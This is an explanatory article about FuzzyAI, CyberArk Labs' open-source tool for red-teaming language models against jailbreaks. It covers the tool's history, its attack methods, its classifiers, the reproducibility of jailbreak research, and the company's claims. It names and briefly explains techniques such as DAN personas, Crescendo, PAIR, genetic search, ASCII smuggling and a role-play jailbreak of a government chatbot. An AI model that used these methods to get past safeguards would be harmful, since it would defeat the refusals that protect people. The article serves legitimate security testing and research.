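# FuzzyAI: CyberArk Labs' open-source tool for testing language models against jailbreaks

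## Why CyberArk Labs built FuzzyAI

FuzzyAI is a free, open-source program for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes requests that a model should refuse, disguises them in many ways, sends them to the model and records which versions get an answer. CyberArk Labs, the research group of the security company CyberArk, released it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 11 December 2024. In its launch announcement, CyberArk (2024) presented it as a way for organisations to find weaknesses in models they use through cloud providers or run themselves.

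### Jailbreaks, and why an identity-security company cares

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further to refuse some requests, a step they call alignment, and many also add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Both kinds of safeguard are called guardrails. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce content its developers trained or configured it to refuse. FuzzyAI automates part of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its weaknesses before others do.

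In *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click*, Shimony and Dvash (2025), two of the tool's makers, attribute jailbreaks to a conflict in how models are designed. Vendors build models to be flexible and helpful, and neither alignment nor filtering is perfect, so an unusually worded request can get past both. Each vendor also aligns its models with its own methods and data, so testing one model provides little information about another.

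CyberArk's main business is identity security. It sells products that control which people and programs may log in to what. A program that logs in with a key or certificate has what the industry calls a machine identity. Lavi Lazarovitz, head of research at CyberArk Labs, connected this to chatbots in *Jailbreaking AI* (2024), an episode of the company's podcast. A customer-service bot often has a machine identity that lets it look up records, change a customer's details or call other services. Anyone who jailbreaks the bot can use that access. Lazarovitz expected companies to give such bots wider permissions over time, which would increase the possible damage. Shimony and Dvash describe a jailbreak that makes a model connected to a database treat the user as an administrator and release the company's data.

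These are scenarios, and the real case CyberArk presented in 2024 was milder. *Operation Grandma* (Shimony and Dvash, 2024) describes a test of a chatbot that Israel's Ministry of Labor had put on its website to answer questions about workers' rights. The bot revealed passages of its source material and the location of a file on a Windows machine. After some role-play with an emotional appeal, it also wrote code for encrypting files and recording keystrokes, though the researchers said the code was poor. Lazarovitz later said that the bot had exposed part of the code that ran it, and he called that kind of result "pretty limited". The harm depends on what the model can access, so part of the remedy is the conventional one of giving the bot as few permissions as possible. CyberArk sells products for doing that, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make the argument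 wrong.

In one of the company's examples, Shimony and Dvash imagine a contract-reviewing agent that approves fraudulent documents because someone has hidden an instruction in a PDF. Security researchers usually call this prompt injection, and it is a different problem from jailbreaking. The agent treats a stranger's text as an order from its operator, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome a trained refusal. Even a model that refuses every forbidden topic could be vulnerable.

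### From fuzzing software to fuzzing models

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues and describes the usual loop. The tester starts with a pool of sample inputs, or seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it, runs the program on the result and checks what happened. If the altered input crashes the program or reaches code that earlier inputs didn't, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for later rounds.

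Coverage feedback made fuzzing powerful. A black-box fuzzer uses only a program's inputs and outputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer (AFL is the best known) also tracks which parts of the program's code each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts. Suppose a program opens a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed signature, and checks them one at a time. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of getting all four right. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer detects a correct first byte because the program moves on to the second check. It keeps that byte and works on the next, needing at most 256 tries for each byte, or 1,024 in all.

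A fuzzer has no such trail to follow in a language model. Whether the model refuses a request or complies with it, the computer runs much the same code, a long series of multiplications and additions for each word, and only the numbers differ. Mark Cherp, who leads a vulnerability research team at CyberArk, made this point to the Israeli news site Ynet before the release, saying that, compared with classical attacks, "there's no simple 'if-then' logic" (Shahaf, *Israeli researchers convinced government AI to teach them*).

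Researchers have looked for a substitute in neuron coverage, which measures how much of the network's internal activity a set of inputs triggers. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary requests and jailbreaks, and proposes using these differences to detect attacks and generate new test cases. But a measure that distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary requests won't necessarily help a fuzzer turn an ordinary request into a jailbreak. Whether coverage can steer a fuzzer towards better tests was still one of the research questions in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally give.

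The other half of the loop, detecting a failure, is even harder. A crash is easy to recognize, but a harmful answer is text, so FuzzyAI uses a classifier to read it and decide whether the jailbreak worked.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. The researchers ran eight attack methods against three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. A simple check for refusal phrases counted it as successful in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second language model, told to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted only 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers looked at one model's 50 answers, they found that 31 merely translated the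 request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

The stricter judge is not necessarily right. In the same study, a third judge, a small model trained on human preferences, found no successes for an attack method that wraps requests in fiction, while the language-model judge found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the answers, so their figures show that the judges disagree but not how often each one errs.

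Academic researchers had built jailbreak fuzzers before CyberArk released its own. Yu, Lin and two colleagues published GPTFuzzer in 2023 and presented *LLM-Fuzzer* at the USENIX Security conference the following year (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Both tools automatically alter jailbreaks that people have written, to replace the slow work of writing attack prompts by hand. GPTFuzzer uses successful attacks, rather than code coverage, to guide its search. A judging model reads each answer, and prompts that worked go back into the pool. When selecting prompts to alter, the tool balances those with a good record against those it has seldom tried. The researchers reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2.

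This kind of feedback is cruder than code coverage because it doesn't distinguish a prompt that almost worked from one that failed completely. The researchers evidently saw this limitation, since the slides for the *LLM-Fuzzer* conference talk (Yu, 2024) list a coverage-guided fuzzer for language models as future work.

### The project in 2024

CyberArk's team had announced such a fuzzer a few months earlier. Eran Shimony, the researcher who has spoken most about the project, said in another podcast episode, CyberArk's *AI Gone Rogue* (2025), that work began at the start of 2024. He said the project had some funding from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that supports industrial research. Shahaf also mentions the agency's support in the Ynet report, but neither source includes the amount.

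On 25 April 2024 Shimony and Cherp presented the project at Insomni'hack, a security conference in Lausanne, in a talk titled "FuzzyAI: Attacking LLMs with Coverage-Guided Fuzzing" (Insomni'hack, *Talks 2024*, 2024). Their abstract for *FuzzyAI* describes a strategy centred on "GaN-based fuzzers and attention-centric detection tools".

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces samples, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. In a fuzzer, the first network would presumably write the attack prompts. GANs have worked far better with images than with text, because a generator that has to choose whole words gets no smooth signal about how to improve. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs each word of its input against the others, and a detector of the kind the abstract mentions would look for signs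 of an attack in those weights. Cherp told Shahaf that filters before and after a model slow it down and can distort the user's input, whereas a defence that recognised an attack from the network's own activity could work in real time without interfering.

The plan was ambitious, and the abstract doesn't specify how the team meant to measure coverage in a language model. Deloffre (2024), who attended the talk, recalls an introduction to how language models work, a demonstration of many ways around their restrictions, and a tool the speakers had built to test them. He doesn't mention coverage, GANs or attention, but his summary is only a few sentences long and he may have left out the technical part.

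By the summer, the team was emphasizing automation. Gal Zror, who ran the innovation lab, told Shahaf that models had become more rigid and that the best-known jailbreak prompts no longer worked on them. The team wanted a machine that would force models to answer, so that the researchers could map the successful attacks and then "immunize" the model against them. The Ministry of Labor test fits this account, since people were finding jailbreaks, and vendors were fixing them, one at a time. The researchers came across the role-playing trick on social media while designing their system, and by the time Zror spoke to Ynet, the ministry's chatbot and most commercial ones had blocked it.

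The team was still interested in the models' internals. In the October podcast, Lazarovitz described research into what the team called a "moral bug", a few points in the network that matter more than others and that the right text might affect, turning a refusal into an answer. He described FuzzyAI as a tool that grew out of the research and tries one known approach after another until something works. CyberArk was already using it on CORA AI, the set of AI features in its own products. The December launch announcement describes a fuzzer with more than ten attack techniques and doesn't mention coverage, GANs or attention.

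Shimony and Dvash, a software engineer at the Labs, wrote the longest explanation of the tool, a post from April 2025. In it they thank Nil Ashkenazi, Niv Rabin and Cherp for contributing to the project. RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Nil Ashkenazi*, also lists Ashkenazi among the people involved in creating FuzzyAI.

### The papers that would not replicate

Shimony said on the podcast that the hardest part of the work was finding out which attacks were real. By his count, more than 500 papers on jailbreaking had appeared by early 2025. The team read hundreds of them but could not reproduce many of the results. When the team wrote to the authors, some admitted that they couldn't repeat their own findings, and others never replied.

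In their April 2025 post, Shimony and Dvash use this to argue for a new tool. They write that many studies tested outdated models, withheld implementation details, lacked standardised benchmarks or failed to revise their conclusions when new evidence emerged. A single framework that ran every attack the same way against current models would let people compare the results.

CyberArk hasn't said which papers failed or how many, so outsiders can't check the complaint directly, but academic work supports it. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) thought it "perhaps more common than not" for jailbreak developers to substantially exaggerate their jailbreaks' effectiveness, and they also blamed the lack of a good standard benchmark. They found that existing automatic judges overstated success compared with human judges. This was partly because jailbreaks that get past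 a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help and then gives a useless answer.

Chance adds to the problem because, as Shimony pointed out, the same input doesn't always produce the same output. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. A paper that allows 90 tries will therefore make the attack look much more effective than it does to a reader who tries it once. When the same researchers changed the number and arrangement of tries for two attack methods on one model, the first method went from leading by 32 percentage points to trailing by 50.

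The best evidence on the other side came later, from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used a team of AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 with the original code to consult and 8 from the paper alone. On average, the attack success rate (here the share of requests that ended in a jailbreak) was 0.26 percentage points above the published figure. This average makes the match look a little closer than it was, because overshoots and undershoots cancel. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and the extremes were 16 below and 20 above. Still, these results would be hard to explain if most published results were illusory.

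The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on one of two common sets of test requests, and they matched each paper's model, settings and, where feasible, its judge. If the original judge counted too many attacks as successful, a faithful reproduction will do the same. CyberArk wanted to know whether an attack worked on the models of 2024. An attack could fail that test because the vendor had since fixed the weakness, even if the paper was correct. These differences can't fully explain Shimony's report that some authors couldn't repeat their own results, though that report rests on his word.

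By April 2025, the problem with benchmarks was more that papers didn't keep to one standard than that none existed. Researchers had published shared test suites, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, in 2024. The industry consortium MLCommons added a more formal one in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 requests, first plainly and then in disguise, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark covers only single text exchanges and leaves out models that can use tools, which worry an identity-security company most.

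MLCommons also lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers see its attack prompts, templates and code, to keep them from attackers. Shimony and Dvash list withheld details as one of the literature's faults. A company can't test its chatbot with attacks it isn't allowed to see. CyberArk wanted developers to run such tests before releasing a model to customers, so it published its attack code for anyone to download.

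## How FuzzyAI worked at its December 2024 release

The best record of the first version is an early, undated copy of the tool's README (its introductory page on GitHub), titled *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*. It describes a program that users run by typing commands, and it lists 13 attack methods. That number is consistent with the "more than ten" in CyberArk's launch announcement, though this copy may date from shortly after the launch.

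### A test run from start to finish

In their April 2025 post, Shimony and Dvash describe a run of a slightly later version with the same basic parts. Their first example tests how Llama 3.2, a small Meta model that runs on the user's own computer, responds to a request for advice on laundering money. The user specifies the target model, the request, an attack method and a classifier. Some attack methods also need an auxiliary model, a second language model that helps write the attack, but the example doesn't name one.

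The attack method in the example rewrites the request in persuasive language. FuzzyAI sends the new version to Llama and passes the answer to the classifier, which decides whether it is harmful. The report contains the model's answer, the classifier's verdict and details of the attack, including the wording that FuzzyAI sent. FuzzyAI cuts the answer short unless the user changes a setting. It can also save all this in a database. The verdict may be wrong, but users can check it by reading the answer. A developer who has fixed a weakness can also send the same wording again to see whether the fix holds.

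Users can also give FuzzyAI a file of requests and several attack methods at once. A file of 100 requests and all 13 methods would produce at least 1,300 disguised prompts, more than a person would want to write and grade by hand. Dvash expected software teams to run such tests routinely. In Channel Insider's *CyberArk Launches FuzzyAI to Test AI Models for Security Risks* (2024), he called FuzzyAI "more of a tool for developers and DevOps teams". DevOps teams build, release and maintain a company's software.

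The choice of classifier limits the choice of attack method. A harmfulness classifier reads a single answer and decides whether it is harmful. A cosine-similarity classifier compares two texts. It works on texts that a program has turned into lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. This classifier needs a second text for comparison, but CyberArk designed the attack methods for classifiers that read one answer. The README therefore warns that some pairings of attack methods and classifiers don't work, though it gives only this example. *Evolving Jailbreaks and Mitigation Strategies in LLMs* (Rabin, 2025) reports that similarity scores also misled the team because a refusal often repeats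 the words of the request.

### Attack methods, models, classifiers and mutators

On CyberArk's podcast in February 2025, Shimony divided the tool into four components. Attack methods generate the prompts, models are the systems being tested, classifiers evaluate the answers, and mutators modify prompts "to make them less detectable as malicious input".

CyberArk meant users to add to these parts, and in its launch announcement it suggested that organisations write attack methods for weaknesses specific to their own field. Ecosyste.ms' *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists FuzzyAI's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. A bank, for example, could write its own attack methods and keep them private. The licence doesn't restrict what people use the program for, so CyberArk's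 statement that FuzzyAI is for ethical testing and research is a request rather than a legal condition.

Shimony found the mutator "especially interesting" as a possible defence. He said it could turn a harmful prompt into a harmless request instead of blocking it. A defender's mutator would have to change a request's meaning, unlike the attacker's mutator he first described, which changes only how the request looks. For example, a question about how to open a neighbour's lock might reach the model as a question about how locks resist picking, and the user would get a useful answer instead of a refusal.

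A defensive mutator would have some of the same problems as a filter. It would have to process every message, including harmless ones, and could distort them, which was Cherp's complaint about input filters when he spoke to Shahaf. It would also take time. Shimony and Dvash estimate that each added guardrail can delay an answer by about a second. A disguise that gets past the target model might also get past the mutator, although rewording every message could break disguises that depend on exact characters. Shimony gave no test results for the idea.

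The sample configuration file in the early README has entries for three of the four components (the model, the attack methods and the classifier) but none for a mutator. The April 2025 walkthrough has no step for choosing a mutator, and the README that Ecosyste.ms copied in July 2025 doesn't mention one. Programmers may have used "mutator" in the code for whatever rewrites a prompt as part of an attack method. There is no sign in the documentation that CyberArk released the defensive version.

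### The models and applications it could test

The early README lists 38 models under seven providers, counting a model twice if two providers sell access to it. The models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One provider, the Israeli developer AI21, may have been added slightly later, since Help Net Security's news item *FuzzyAI* doesn't list it. The program returned an error if a user requested a cloud model that wasn't in its list, but the user could add the model's name to the code.

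The meaning of a test result depended on how FuzzyAI connected to the model. When it connected directly to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it tested the model with whatever guardrails that developer provided, but without the customer's own instructions, filters or data. FuzzyAI could also reach GPT models through Microsoft's Azure and Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft and Amazon sell their own content filters, so a model might refuse more requests there if the customer had switched one on.

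The largest group in the README, 16 of the 38 models, runs on the user's own computer through a program called Ollama. FuzzyAI could also use models downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. A test on a local model mostly measures the guardrails its developer trained into it. The downloaded file doesn't change by itself, so a company can repeat a test on the same model months later, whereas a cloud provider may have updated its version in the meantime.

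Two of the local models, llama2-uncensored and dolphin-llama3, are versions that other people had modified to refuse less. Jailbreaking them shows little, because they have few refusals left to overcome. They could be useful as auxiliary models, since an ordinary model may refuse to help write attacks, but the README doesn't explain why they are included.

The most relevant option for companies that have built their own chatbot is the custom REST connection, which lets FuzzyAI send prompts to an application over the web. According to a later copy of the README, also titled *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, the user provides a file containing a web request in the format the application accepts, and FuzzyAI sends its prompts in that format. Each prompt then goes through the whole application, including the company's instructions to the model and any filters.

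A jailbreak found this way shows that the application failed, but not which part caused the failure. Running the same requests against the bare model can help locate the cause. If the bare model refuses a request that the application answers, the company's own instructions may have weakened the refusal. The company's additions are probably blocking the request if only the application refuses it.

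CyberArk worried most about chatbots misusing their access to other systems, which a harmfulness classifier is poorly suited to detecting. The classifier reads the application's reply, so it could miss that a chatbot had changed a customer's record if the reply was polite. It could also pass a reply that leaked confidential instructions if the instructions contained nothing harmful. Users can write their own classifiers, including one that looks for leaked text, but to detect a changed record they would also have to check the system that stores it.

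FuzzyAI also handled only text, so it couldn't test whether an image would get past the guardrails of a model like GPT-4o, which could accept images. Shimony and Dvash describe attacks through images, audio and video as a direction for future research.

### The 14 modes

The README lists 14 attack modes. One, "Default", sends the request unchanged. The other 13 are attack methods, which fall into five families.

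| Family | How it works | Methods at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | Hides a request in unusual text, such as a puzzle or a picture made of characters | ArtPrompt, WordGame, Hallucinations |
| Persuasion and framing | Gives the model a reason to answer, such as an emotional appeal or a hypothetical setting | Taxonomy-based paraphrasing, Back To The Past, Please, Thought Experiment |
| Personas | Asks the model to play a character without restrictions | DAN ("Do Anything Now") |
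| Long or multi-turn conversations | Wears down refusals with a long invented dialogue, or approaches the forbidden subject over several messages | Many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo, ActorAttack |
| Automated search | Tries many versions of a prompt and uses the results to improve later ones | PAIR, Genetic |

The families overlap, and Hallucinations, which the README describes only by the title of its source paper, is the hardest to place.

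Most of the methods came from other people. For eight of them, the README cites academic papers published between September 2023 and October 2024. It credits many-shot jailbreaking to Anthropic's research and links to a GitHub page for DAN, a prompt that had circulated among ChatGPT users. It gives no reference for the remaining three, Back To The Past, Please and Thought Experiment. Shimony said that CyberArk invented Back To The Past, which presents a request as a question about history, and that some of the tool's most effective methods came from the team. Please and Thought Experiment are probably CyberArk's as well, but they are such simple changes of wording that many people must have tried something similar.

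Shimony said the team tested many published methods and included those that worked well. He also talked about testing distorted spelling and translation into other languages, but neither is among the 14 modes. The README doesn't give success rates for the included methods, so users can't use it to compare published attacks with simpler methods such as adding "please".

FuzzyAI can help testers measure how much an attack method adds, because its Default option sends requests in their plain form as a control. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests when an attack method disguises them, and 8 of the same 100 in their plain form. The disguise has added only 22 percentage points, but without the plain run, the tester would credit it with all 30.

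Comparing an attack method with a plain request is fair only if both get the same number of tries. If a model answers a plain request 5% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 20 independent tries is about 64%. An attack method that makes 20 attempts could therefore seem more effective than a single plain request even if its rewriting made no difference.

FuzzyAI came with nine data files, several of which contain harmful requests that a tester can use as is. Another contains requests already reworded in the style of Back To The Past, and one contains persuasive prompts. According to the README, some of the prompts contain deliberate grammatical mistakes because these seemed to work better. This slightly weakens the control, since a "plain" request from these files may already include such a mistake.

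Two of the files contain harmless requests. The README doesn't explain their purpose, but a tester could use them to check whether a chatbot refuses requests it should answer, or whether a classifier flags innocent answers. With only harmful requests, a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to customers.

### Is FuzzyAI a fuzzer?

The README lists mutation-based, generation-based and "intelligent" fuzzing as features but doesn't connect these terms to particular attack methods. In ordinary software testing, a mutation-based fuzzer alters existing inputs, while a generation-based one builds new inputs from a description of the format a program expects. The README also lists the generation of both valid and invalid inputs. That distinction matters for a program that opens image files but hardly applies to a language model, which will accept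 almost any text.

Whether the tool learns from the target's answers is a better test of its name. Shimony described a process in which "we mutate the prompt until we find a way to bypass the restriction", and two of the launch methods clearly work this way. In PAIR, one model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judging model gives feedback that the first model uses to write a better prompt. The Genetic method starts by adding random strings of text to a request. Rabin explains that it scores each string by how strongly the target refuses, keeps those with the weakest refusals, and combines and alters them to make the next batch.

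The Genetic method's score partly addresses a weakness of earlier jailbreak fuzzers such as GPTFuzzer, which recorded only whether a prompt had worked. The score measures the strength of a refusal, so it can guide the search before any prompt has worked. It is still a rough guide, because a more hesitant refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model is close to answering.

Crescendo and ActorAttack are harder to classify because the README doesn't specify whether FuzzyAI changes its later messages in response to the target's answers. Both methods hold a conversation, so the target's earlier answers stay in its context and influence its later ones. The other nine methods, as the README describes them, rewrite the request without using the target's answers. Some can produce several versions, but they don't use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

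FuzzyAI is a fuzzer if fuzzing means automated testing with many varied inputs, and Shimony defined the term about that broadly on the podcast. Shimony and Dvash acknowledge that the tool "differs from traditional fuzzing", and Rabin prefers the term "semantic fuzzing" because the attacks work through the meaning of language. Only PAIR and Genetic clearly qualify under a stricter definition that requires a loop that learns from each result. The README doesn't describe any shared pool that would let a success with one method improve another. Most of the release is better described as a collection of known attacks with a program that runs them and grades the answers.

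A chatbot that withstands every FuzzyAI attack may still be vulnerable to others. The nine fixed methods each test one kind of disguise that people already knew about. PAIR and Genetic can find wording that nobody has tried before, but each searches in only one way.

The early README doesn't mention the coverage-guided search that Shimony and Cherp had announced in April, but CyberArk continued to study what happens inside models. At the 2025 RSA Conference, Cherp and his colleague Shaked Reiner presented three ways of examining a network during a jailbreak, described in SC Media's *Using an ‘MRI’ for neural networks to understand LLM jailbreaks* (2025). They switched off one layer at a time to see which layers the model needed to resist. They also measured how strongly each layer favoured words of refusal, and compared the network's activity during successful and failed jailbreaks.

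Measurements like these could in principle guide a fuzzer. If two prompts got the same written refusal but one produced a weaker tendency to refuse inside the network, the fuzzer could keep that one and alter it further. But the researchers worked on models such as Llama 3, whose internals anyone can inspect, so FuzzyAI could have used the technique only on local models. SC Media's report on the talk doesn't mention FuzzyAI, and the README that Ecosyste.ms copied in July 2025 still didn't mention coverage.

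## Changes, claims and reception since the release

### What CyberArk added

CyberArk made most of its visible additions within about seven months of the launch. Copies of the project that other GitHub users made at different times show the order of these additions in their READMEs. One copy of *FuzzyAI Fuzzer* has two attack methods, support for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a web interface that are all missing from the early version. A later copy adds a third new method, OpenAI's o3 model and a set of notebooks. The README that Ecosyste.ms copied on 13 July 2025 adds a fourth new method, bringing the total to 17, not counting the option of sending a request unchanged.

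The first two new methods were ASCII smuggling, which hides instructions in characters that a model can read but a person can't see, and best-of-n sampling, which tries many variations of a request until one gets an answer. The shuffle attack rearranges a request so that the model can still interpret it but may no longer refuse. According to the README, CyberArk implemented only the text half of this method, not the image half. Academic framing, which presents a request as scholarly or historical research, resembles the existing Back To The Past method.

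Adding ASCII smuggling extended the tool slightly beyond jailbreaks, because attackers can also use its invisible text for prompt injection. Best-of-n sampling made results harder to compare, because its success rate rises with the number of variations the tester allows.

The web interface, which CyberArk labels experimental, guides users through choosing a model, attack method and classifier. Evelyn Yee, who maintains a catalogue of AI testing tools, found it "extremely similar" in function to the typed commands. The notebooks combine explanations with code the reader can run. Shimony and Dvash link to one that shows how to build guardrails, so the project now includes some material on defence. By July 2025 developers could also install FuzzyAI inside an existing Python project, which makes it easier to call from a company's own test programs.

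### Maintenance and the change of owner

The Ecosyste.ms entry gives 13 July 2025 as the date of the last change to the code. Ecosyste.ms collected its data less than two hours after that change, so the entry can't show whether work continued afterwards.

Work on FuzzyAI continued, and the latest dated evidence of it is from February 2026. *LLM - Red Team* (2026), a list of security tools that was current in early April 2026, gives 6 February 2026 for FuzzyAI in a column headed only "Date", which appears to mean the last change to the code. An unofficial mirror of the GitHub page from July 2026, also titled *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, includes an instruction for the web interface that the July 2025 README lacks, though CyberArk could have added it at any time in between. It is unclear whether anyone has changed the code since February 2026.

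The mirror lists the same 17 methods and the same models as the README of a year earlier. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models it lists are o3, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all several generations behind what those companies offer at the end of 2026. Users can still test a newer model by adding its name or connecting to it through their own application.

The age of the attack methods is a bigger problem. The most recent paper in the README dates from January 2025, and vendors have had time to train their models against it. Shimony and Dvash already acknowledged in April 2025 that the persuasion method in their first example "may not be fully effective on the newest LLMs". If a current model resists all 17 methods, this shows only that it can resist old attacks.

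CyberArk had not published a numbered release of FuzzyAI by July 2026, so two companies that tested their chatbots with it six months apart could have used different code under the same name.

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, completed its purchase of CyberArk on 11 February 2026, five days after the last dated change to FuzzyAI. The announcement by Palo Alto Networks (2026) mentions neither FuzzyAI nor CyberArk Labs. By June the CyberArk business was using the brand name Idira, according to CBINEWS's *Palo Alto CEO：CyberArk整合已超预期，智能体身份安全成下一战场* (2026). The July mirror still shows the project under CyberArk's name, with a CyberArk contact address. There is no evidence that the purchase affected FuzzyAI. The five-day gap is at most a hint that it did, because the list that dates the last change ends two months after the purchase.

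In March 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, published *Open, Closed and Broken*, which describes a new prompt-fuzzing method inspired by genetic algorithms, the same general idea as FuzzyAI's Genetic method. Palo Alto Networks has given no public sign of whether it will merge the two lines of work, maintain both or let FuzzyAI lapse.

### "Every major tested AI model"

In its launch announcement, CyberArk (2024) stated that FuzzyAI had "jailbroken every major tested AI model". It didn't name the models or give the number of attempts, the requests or the success rates. The early README, *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, lists 38 models on which CyberArk says it tested the attacks, but gives no results for any of them. Later versions of the README describe the models as supported and drop the statement about testing.

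On CyberArk's podcast in February 2025, the host asked Shimony about a report that the team had jailbroken 20 of the most widely used models. Shimony said the team had jailbroken every model they tested, "at least at some point in time". He added that this didn't mean all of them were easy to exploit today, because developers often block a technique once it becomes well known.

With this qualification, a model counts as jailbroken if one attempt ever worked, even if the vendor fixed the weakness a week later. The launch announcement omits the qualification, so a customer could easily take it to mean that FuzzyAI would break any major model on demand.

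Shimony and Dvash's April 2025 post, *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click*, has an even bolder title but provides little more evidence. It shows individual successes against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. For Claude, the two researchers finished the demonstration by pasting a similar prompt into Claude's own website. Neither the post nor any of the README copies contains a table of models, attempts and success rates, although the post criticises other researchers for similar omissions. CyberArk published its code, so anyone can run new tests, but nobody can check the launch claim without knowing which tests CyberArk ran.

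An illustration with invented numbers shows how little such a claim requires. Suppose a model gives in to 1% of attempts, and a tester tries the 13 launch methods on 10 requests, making 130 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

The tester has a 73% chance of finding at least one jailbreak to announce for a model that refuses 99 times out of 100. With 100 requests instead of 10, the chance is above 99.99%, and the tester would almost certainly jailbreak each of 20 such models. These figures are only a guide, because real attempts are not fully independent. If one disguise works on a model, similar ones may work too.

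A rare success can still matter, because an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can keep trying until it comes. Unit 42 writes, "Small failure rates become reliable when attackers can automate at volume." But CyberArk's claim does not distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 80% of the time.

The classifier can also distort the result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

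| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are right. A tester who counted flags would report a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate was 2%. If the model had given no harmful answers at all, the same classifier would have flagged about 50 answers. False alarms are therefore most misleading for the safest models. Reading all 67 flagged answers would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the two harmful answers the classifier missed. CyberArk's researchers may have read their results before the launch, but the company hasn't described any such check.

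Later work makes the general claim plausible. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks spread over several messages, and each model failed some of the time. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it has a similar commercial interest, but it published failure rates. The lowest was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off was 88.30%, according to a Cisco blog post about the study. Both models would count as "jailbroken", but Grok failed about 11 times as often, a difference that would matter to a company choosing between them.

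Cisco also reports single-message and multi-message attacks separately. In its earlier study of eight open-weight models, multi-message attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message ones. FuzzyAI includes both kinds, so an overall success rate would depend heavily on how many of each the tester ran.

A sound report of a FuzzyAI test would give the test date, the exact version of each model and the service used to reach it. FuzzyAI has no numbered releases, so the report would identify the FuzzyAI code by its commit, the label attached to each saved change. It would describe the requests and attack methods, state how many tries each request got, and include results for plain requests given the same number of tries. It would give separate success rates for each model and method and state whether they count attempts or requests. People would also need to check a sample of the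 classifier's verdicts, including answers it passed as harmless.

The rates also need margins of error, especially when no attack succeeds. If all 130 independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. FuzzyAI can already save the prompts, answers and verdicts from a run, so much of the material for such a report should be easy to collect.

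### Press and community reception

The trade press mostly repeated the announcement. Help Net Security reproduced its list of features almost word for word, and DEVOPSdigest's *CyberArk Releases FuzzyAI* and Security MEA's *CyberArk Unveils FuzzyAI* reprinted long passages. Techzine's *CyberArk clarifies AI models with FuzzyAI* attributed the jailbreak claim to the company and was mildly sceptical about the company's talk of a growing community, which it said was to be expected of an open-source project. Channel Insider did more reporting than the others and interviewed Shimony and Dvash. Help Net Security, Techzine and Channel Insider did not report trying the tool.

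The claim became broader when Channel Insider and iTWire left out the word "major". Channel Insider wrote that FuzzyAI had jailbroken "every model it tested". Its version of a quotation from Peretz Regev, CyberArk's chief product officer, also lacks the word, so CyberArk may have sent out more than one version of its text. By March 2026, Suphi Cankurt had stated the claim as fact in the FuzzyAI entry on AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools. Cankurt also credits FuzzyAI with techniques for extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. The launch announcement mentions that ability, but none of the 17 methods in the README is specifically for it.

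CyberArk timed the launch for Black Hat Europe, a security conference in London, and scheduled a capture-the-flag contest there. In such contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Shimony planned to present an update at Black Hat Asia in Singapore the following April.

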